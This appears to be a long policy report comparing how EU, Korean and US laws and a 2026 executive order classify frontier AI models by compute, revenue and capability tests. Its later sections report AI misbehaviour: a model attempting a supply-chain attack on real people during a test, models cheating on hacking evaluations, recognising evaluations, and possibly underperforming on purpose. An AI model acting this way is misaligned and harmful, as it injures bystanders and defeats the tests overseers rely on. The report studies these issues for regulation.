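In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose measuring capability directly. They start with benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, then use principal component analysis to find the few underlying abilities that explain most of the differences between models' scores. In earlier research that they cite, three such components explained 97% of the variation. The analysis gives each benchmark a weight, and the combined score shows whether a model reaches the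 level of a chosen reference model.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would let a model that does badly on individual benchmarks skip the rest, to save work. They also propose safeguards against providers deliberately making their models underperform, and would update the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reference in their example, but left the choice of an actual reference model to the authority because it involves law and policy as well as science. With GPT-4o as the reference, most leading models released since would probably qualify for the upper tier. With a reference model from late 2026, only a few would. Measuring capability directly would cover efficient models that the compute threshold misses, but the Commission would still have to decide how close to the best a model must be to qualify.

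## The frontier tiers in Korea and the US states

Korea and the three American states set their compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Under their laws, no authority can designate a dangerous model that used less compute, as the European Commission can. The laws also add conditions that narrow what they cover. Korea considers a system's technology and risk, and the states apply most duties only to companies with high revenue.

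### Korea's conditions for high-performance AI

Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The government set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also required that the system use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of serious effects on people. Eichen notes that the duties apply only if a system meets every condition. A draft notice from September 2025 already combined the threshold with risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts.

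The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold is among the most capable, though the provider can argue otherwise. Korea also requires the model to be close to the state of the art. GPT-4.5, which CSIS counts among the models above 10^26 FLOP, no longer is, so it probably would not qualify. An efficient model such as Kimi K2.5 would fall below the compute threshold, no matter how dangerous it was.

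A company with a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Lee points out that a system could be both high-performance and high-impact, and would then be subject to both sets of duties. A loan-screening service built on a frontier model might be an example.

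Companies have had little official detail on how to carry out the safety duties. In August 2026, seven months after the act took effect, the ministry's notice on the subject was still a draft. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) ("Opinion on the draft notice on how to carry out the duty to ensure AI safety"), the software trade group BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the government had finished revising the act.

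### Does any model qualify in Korea?

In September 2025, the government held that no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10^26 FLOP, though it expected some to do so, according to The Asia Business Daily. When the act took effect in January 2026, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government still believed no existing model met the criteria. The ministry does not appear to have named a model that does since then.

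The September position is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI had released two months earlier. However, xAI may never have given the ministry a compute figure. The January position is easier to defend because a model above the threshold can still fail one of the other conditions. It would be hard to maintain in December 2026, because several newer models have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and the strongest are good at breaking into networks.

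When Korea's safety duties for frontier AI took effect, the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, and California's law had been in force for three weeks. Korean officials described their duties as a world first, which is true only in a narrow sense, if at all.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, criticised the draft decree as too weak in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that compute does not reliably predict risk and that legislators should drop it as the criterion. ITIF wants Korea's AI safety institute to test models after companies deploy them in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings.

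ITIF's proposal would produce better evidence of how AI behaves in ordinary use, but tests after deployment could come too late to prevent harm from a model that can break into networks.

The government responds that it meant to start small. According to Jie, the ministry says the act is mainly supposed to help the Korean AI industry grow, with basic safeguards against the risks of more powerful systems. Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that legislators had passed it because they "needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", not because it was perfect. The government may also extend the grace period on enforcement, depending on international standards and the market.

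An almost empty class costs companies little, and it can fill up without new legislation as developers use more compute.

### Who is a frontier developer in the American laws

The three state laws use almost the same words to define a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California act; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's act. All three laws apply the $500 million revenue test to the previous calendar year.

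The definitions differ slightly for a company that has not finished training. Illinois covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, without the words about intention that the other two states use. This will rarely matter, but a company that planned to pass the threshold and stopped at 8 × 10^25 operations could argue more easily in Illinois that it had never begun to train a frontier model.

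The laws are less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. If a start-up downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it for a day, the result is arguably another frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". The start-up has used very little, so it most likely has no duties.

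New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition almost any popular online model will meet. It also exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York. California's act has neither provision, as the policy analyst Justine Gluck notes in a side-by-side table for the Future of Privacy Forum (*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

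### What counts as a catastrophic risk

None of these definitions asks whether a model is dangerous. The laws bring in danger at a later step, when they say what developers must assess and report, and they do so through the idea of a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

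- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

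The "single incident" wording leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents. If the coding agent from the earlier example broke into 1,000 companies and did $2 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but no break-in would come near the limit on its own. The campaign would pass the limit only if a court treated it as one incident. An attack that shut down a region's hospitals could pass the limit by itself.

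The entry on cyberattacks also requires that no person meaningfully oversees the attack. An attack may therefore fall outside it if a criminal uses the agent as an assistant and approves each step, even if the attack does far more than $1 billion of damage. The entry on weapons has no such condition, so expert-level help with a biological weapon counts even if a person directs every step.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a model's weights (including theft) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The other two kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state laws therefore do not require a company to report the theft of its weights until someone is hurt, whereas the European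 Commission expects providers to report such a theft.

California's legislators chose this limit deliberately. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislative session ended, they narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, one of several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. New York's legislature originally went further. In the version it passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), theft of a model's weights was a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if it had hurt no one.

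### Duties on every frontier developer and duties on large ones

The statutes assign different duties to two groups of companies, but summaries of the laws sometimes fail to distinguish the groups. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, opens by saying that Illinois requires "frontier model developers" to publish a safety framework and register with the state. The law firm's own detailed account shows that only large frontier developers have to do either.

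| Duty | Who must comply | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
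| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with a new model | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement about the company and its owners | Large ones only | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large ones only | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

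If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The basic facts are the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A small frontier developer could publish all of this on one web page without mentioning whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

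A large frontier developer must also publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, whether it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it.

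Under the state laws, each company writes its own framework, which sets the level of danger at which it must act and the safety measures it will take. The law then requires the company to follow that framework. As Gluck notes, neither California nor New York clearly requires any particular test. A large developer could therefore comply by keeping modest promises, although customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework and criticise it.

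Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, so smaller ones face little risk of state enforcement if they ignore their few duties. However, California lets safety staff sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them. This protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from it in the final amendments.

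*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork", though they differ mainly on deadlines, registration and audits.

### Models that a company keeps for its own use

A company that uses its strongest model only internally does not "deploy" it under the state laws, so it has no duty to publish anything specifically about that model. The California committee considered this a serious gap because the worst risks may appear well before release.

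The laws partly close the gap for large frontier developers. These developers' frameworks must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer may choose that other schedule, but in New York the state's supervisory office must agree to it.

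The statutes require companies to send these summaries to a state agency and exempt the summaries from public-records laws, so the public will not see them. Gluck's comparison suggests instead that companies must publish them. An earlier version of California's bill would have made them public, according to the committee. The duty covers only "any assessment" that a company makes, so how much the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the company examines its own models.

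A smaller frontier developer sends no summaries. If it trains a model that can break into networks and keeps it in-house, the state will learn about the model only after a critical safety incident or if an employee reports a danger.

### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois's yearly audits of large frontier developers begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes one, whichever is later. The company and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who understand frontier model safety.

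The company must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

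This audit checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, reports and internal use. It can show that a company ran the tests it promised, but the auditor does not have to judge whether those tests were good enough or whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The audit is still useful, because in the other two states the public and the attorney general have only the company's word that it follows its framework.

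Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to be available at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence that the act demands. California's bill also once required independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

### Tests that legislators considered and dropped

California and New York both considered a different test before choosing the combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. S.B. 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. New York's legislature copied both conditions in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act. Under that version, developers would calculate the cost by multiplying the computing used in the final training run by average American cloud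 prices at the start of training.

Training the invented model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP takes 50,000 chips 69 days, or about 83 million chip-hours. At a cloud price of $2 an hour, the training run costs about $167 million, and the model meets the cost test. If the price falls to $1.20, the same run costs slightly less than $100 million, and the model no longer meets the test, although its capabilities are the same. The cost test therefore becomes more lenient whenever computing gets cheaper. This spares cheap training runs from regulation, but it also exempts models that a compute threshold alone would have covered.

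The 2025 version of the RAISE Act also contained the abandoned clause on distilled models, which applied if the compute cost more than $5 million. The 30-billion-parameter student model from the earlier example would cost almost exactly $5 million to train on the same chips at $2 an hour, so a small change in the cloud price would have changed whether the clause applied.

The clause's larger weakness was that the act placed duties only on a "large developer", defined as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had no duties, even though its model legally counted as a frontier model. The clause would mainly have covered small models from companies that also trained very large ones.

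According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Hochul negotiated the changes with lawmakers after the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The final text also dropped a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

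In California, the most important change for the future came in September 2025, when legislators removed a provision of S.B. 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. They instead asked the state's Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. S.B. 1047 would have given a similar power to a new Board of Frontier Models, which could have updated which models the law covered. The September amendments to S.B. 53 also raised its revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

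The table applies these tests, and the spending thresholds in Michigan's H.B. 4668 ($5 million on one model and $100 million in a year), to four hypothetical companies that each pay $2 per chip-hour. The start-up in the last row spends at most $6 million on models in the year.

| Company | S.B. 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 version | Current state laws | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology group with $20 billion in revenue and a model at 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | All duties | Covered |
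| Laboratory with $100 million in revenue, large investors and a model at 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Technology group with $20 billion in revenue and a best model at 9 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | No duties | Covered |
| Start-up that distils a rival's frontier model for $6 million | Not covered | Model covered, but no duties | No duties | Not covered |

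No test in the table places duties on the start-up in the last row, even though its model could be very capable. Only a test of the model itself or a power of designation would cover the start-up.

### What the revenue test adds and loses

A revenue test protects small companies from duties that need a legal department and a safety team. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is also easy to check, because companies already calculate it for tax authorities and investors. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large group from avoiding the duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

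But a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A model that could help someone make a weapon is no safer if its developer has few customers. The laboratory in the second row of the table has trained the same model as the technology group in the first. It needs about $167 million for the final training run, and investors can provide that before it sells anything. Investors count as affiliates only if they control the company, so a laboratory may have several very rich backers and still be small under these laws.

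The test also takes effect with a delay. If a company's revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Leading AI companies have grown quickly enough for the delay to matter.

The legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the findings of S.B. 53, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. By then, a dangerous model might already be available for download.

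### Regulating the company instead of the model

The revenue test raises the question of whether legislators should regulate AI companies as a whole. Several of the state duties already concern a company's conduct across its projects more than any one model. These include protecting weights from theft, managing the internal use of AI and letting employees report dangers.

There is a reasonable case for going further and covering every company that spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer can avoid a model threshold by training a more efficient model or by distilling a large one into a small one, but it still needs researchers, chips and money to do advanced work. A spending threshold would cover the technology group whose best model is at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also cover experiments that no count of training compute includes, and models that the company has not yet decided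 to release. A company could tell from its budget whether the law applied, without estimating the compute of each model.

The current state laws do not do this. A large frontier developer's framework must apply to its "frontier models", and the company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys one. If OpenAI releases a small model that it distilled from a large one and trained with less than 10^26 operations, neither duty applies to the small model, despite OpenAI's size. Revenue is a condition in addition to compute, so it can only reduce the number of companies with full duties.

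A test based on a company's research spending would cover harmless projects at large companies unless the duties were limited to serious risks, and it would still miss a small team with one very dangerous model. Research spending is also harder for outsiders to see than revenue, and companies could classify it to suit themselves. The strongest version would probably place duties on large developers that cover all their general-purpose models, and use a separate test for dangerous models from anyone else.

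### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The state's register of agency reports lists the first report as due on that date (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). According to the Assembly committee, the department may propose criteria based on capabilities rather than only adjusting the numerical thresholds.

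The act requires the department to consider how easily companies can determine their status before they begin training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must also consult researchers, companies and the open-source community, and consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law defines the same classes, the department should follow it as far as the state act's purposes allow.

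These instructions favour compute and revenue, because a capability test is more complicated and cannot be run until the model exists. The department will have to weigh that against the act's instruction that the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", because a fixed compute threshold may not match the frontier for long.

The department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes another law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Letting the attorney general make the changes could have been faster, but companies would have had less certainty, and an elected official could have brought new companies under the law without a legislative vote.

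New York will have a similar yearly report from 2028, and Illinois from 2029. New York's supervisory office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules to implement the act and add reporting and publication requirements. The act does not expressly let the office change the compute or revenue thresholds.

### Federal law and the state laws

Congress could override all three acts. S.B. 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The effect of a future federal act on the state laws would depend on its wording. A ban on state rules about AI models in general would probably end them, while a federal incident-reporting duty might leave their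 frameworks and audits in place.

California and New York have also prepared for federal rules alongside their own. A developer may follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents if the state has designated it as at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. This option covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires copies of the reports.

Under Illinois's broader provision, a company that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. But the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. Latham & Watkins suggests that the Trump administration could create such a standard by building on its June 2026 order. Because the order's reviews are voluntary, they would not meet the audit requirement.

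## Deciding by tests of what a model can do

A law could also regulate models based on direct tests of dangerous capabilities. The coding agent would then be regulated if it broke into a test network, regardless of its advertised purpose or how little compute its developer used. The EU partly takes this approach. It defines its upper tier by capability and lets the European Commission consider test results, but it has not set a test or a threshold score. In the United States, the only criterion in a June 2026 executive order is a model's performance on hacking tests.

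### What lawmakers would have to choose

To classify models by tests, lawmakers have to settle five things:

- The harm. Nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general, but a tester can check whether it takes over a company network without human help.
- The tests. These range from short puzzles to simulated attacks that last for days.
- The pass mark, including how many attempts a model gets and how much computing it may use on each.
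- The tester. A developer knows its own model best but gains from a low score, while a government agency needs expert staff and secure computers.
- The timing, for instance during training, before release or after a major update.

The pass mark for a capability test is hard to choose because different ways of scoring the same test can cover different models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step network attack that the UK's AISI uses as a test. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. A rule that required success in half of the attempts would not have covered it, but one that required half of the steps on average would have. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. The second rule would also have covered Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and had never finished the attack.

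Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 30% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). An agency that tests the model only three times has a 34% chance that every attempt fails (0.7^3), and might then clear the model. Criminals can usually repeat an attack that costs little to run, so a law on hacking needs to treat a model as capable even at a low success rate, and to require many test attempts.

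### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency has this role rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

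The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A leaked draft had set the access period at 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

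Early access is partly meant to help defenders. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could then find weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker did.

The order has no compute threshold, so an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5 could qualify if it were good enough at hacking. But its Chinese developer is unlikely to submit a model to the NSA. Officials can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, but only after release, when it is too late for a 30-day review. AISI and CAISI have jointly tested a later Kimi model, K3, and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

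The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for AI models. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, the administration could not have lawfully created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision.

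### Export controls on two named models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and seven weeks before the tests were due, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, says the controls removed both models from public access. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Both descriptions can be right if Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, which seems the most likely explanation.

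The department regulated particular models without first defining a class of models. This is fast and can cover a dangerous model regardless of its training compute or intended purpose. But a rival can keep selling an equally capable model until officials name that model too, and developers can't tell in advance whether their next model will face restrictions.

OpenAI was affected next. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

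Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the order actually established involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress agrees and says the export controls starkly contradict the order's promise not to license models.

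The promise is narrower than that criticism implies. The clause means only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, so the government can still use its powers under other laws, such as export controls. The critics have a better case about the effect on companies, since a developer that has just seen a competitor lose access to its market will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

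The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a power of this kind. It wants Congress to make the power temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Without disclosure, outsiders could not tell whether officials had restricted a model because of its abilities or because of a dispute with its developer. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

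### After the August deadline

The agencies finished the framework on time, according to an official cited by CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (*The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

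*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same on 13 October and noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. The public therefore knows who classifies American models by capability, but not the tests, the pass mark or which models have reached it.

### What the UK tests found

AISI publishes much more about its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models on AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one and followed many standard defensive practices.

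The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
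| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke in, belongs to the series that the Trump administration had held back in June. The restriction may still have been justified, because many real networks have weaker defences than Zero Energy.

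Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. The range had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.

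The most important limitation for a legal test is that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. They began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately in the next version.

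Testing a model with its safeguards off makes sense if the aim is to classify it, because a thief who steals the weights, or a customer who gets around the refusals, can use the abilities that the safeguards block. But the results are weak evidence of how dangerous the public version is. A law could use the test without safeguards to decide a model's class, and a second test with safeguards to decide whether the developer may release it.

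### How the choice of test changes the answer

The security company Irregular also tested two of these models on FrontierCyber, which requires models to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved an Elite challenge.

The table applies some hypothetical rules to the published results:

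| Rule for a covered model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into Zero Energy at least once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks into Zero Energy for $200 or less in at least half of its runs | No | No | Yes |
| Succeeds on at least half of FrontierCyber's Easy challenges | No | Yes | Not in the comparison |
| Solves an Elite FrontierCyber challenge | No | No | Not in the comparison |

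GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy every time, but its median cost of $429 exceeded the rule's $200 limit. A cost limit like this would suit a law aimed at ordinary criminals better than one aimed at foreign governments, because governments can spend more.

Difficulty labels such as "hard" are an unreliable basis for a legal threshold. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of FrontierCyber's Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. A regulator would have to check what the challenges involve before using their labels in a rule.

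### Late results and outdated tests

A model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published its safety report on 17 November, and AISI's results followed two weeks later. A regulator that had to decide before release would have had four days, unless the law made OpenAI wait.

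During that time, employees can already use the model and thieves can steal it. Developers can reduce this problem by testing partly trained versions, for example each time the training compute doubles. But an ability may still appear between two tests.

Testing can also be dangerous. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. A law that requires tests of dangerous models therefore also needs rules for the laboratories that do the testing.

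Tests go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Once every new model passes a test, the results no longer show which model is the most capable.

This is a serious problem for a law aimed at the most advanced models, as the EU's definition is, but less so for a law aimed at a particular harm. A model that can take over a well-defended network is still dangerous when ten competing models can do the same, so the law can keep the old test until defences improve. But the law would cover more and more models, and the regulator would need enough staff to supervise them.

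### When a low score proves little

A model can fail a test because the testers gave it too little time, computing power or guidance. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes which tasks a model can solve and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. AISI describes its results as the minimum a model can do.

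Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer. A regulator could deal with both errors by giving models large budgets and good tools, reading the records of successful runs, and repeating the test when someone finds a better way to use the model.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring?"). The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then behaved differently.

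Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in its behavioural tests. A judge connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

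The danger with tests of ability is that a model may deliberately do badly, which makes a failure harder to interpret than a pass. Recognising a test cannot give a model skills it lacks, so the twelve successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra are good evidence of its ability even if it knew throughout that it was being tested. Lawmakers could therefore place a model in the regulated class as soon as it passes, but require more evidence than a failed test before removing it.

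Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model attacks people without permission, are harder to interpret, whether the model passes or fails. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

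### Secret tests and other harms

Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet the NSA's threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. The LessWrong post on the order adds that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so even the people who build a model may not be able to learn how the government judges it.

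A government has good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them, and a detailed description of a successful attack could help criminals. But the government can keep the tasks secret and still publish which harm it is testing for, the type of test and the pass mark. It could also let a developer challenge the result before a judge or experts with security clearance.

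The NSA's tests also cover only one harm. A model could be poor at hacking and still give expert help with a biological weapon. Developers already assess such risks separately. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's safety report on the two models, lists separate sections for biological threats, autonomy and cyber.

A model's ability to help cause biological harm is harder to test than its ability to hack. AISI can let a model take over a simulated network, but no responsible tester would let one help to make a dangerous virus. Testers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a model answers expert questions or helps with a harmless laboratory task. A law that covered both harms would probably need a separate test and pass mark for each.

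### Using compute to decide which models to test

A law could combine a compute threshold with tests to offset some of the weaknesses of each. It could require tests for every model above the threshold and impose the stricter duties only on models that the tests show are capable enough. Developers would know before training that they had to arrange a test. An older model such as GPT-4 could leave the regulated class without a lawsuit or a new law.

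President Biden's 2023 order required companies with models above its threshold to report the results of their safety tests, but it did not use those results to classify models. In the EU, a provider can use test results to argue for an exemption, but doing so does not postpone its duties.

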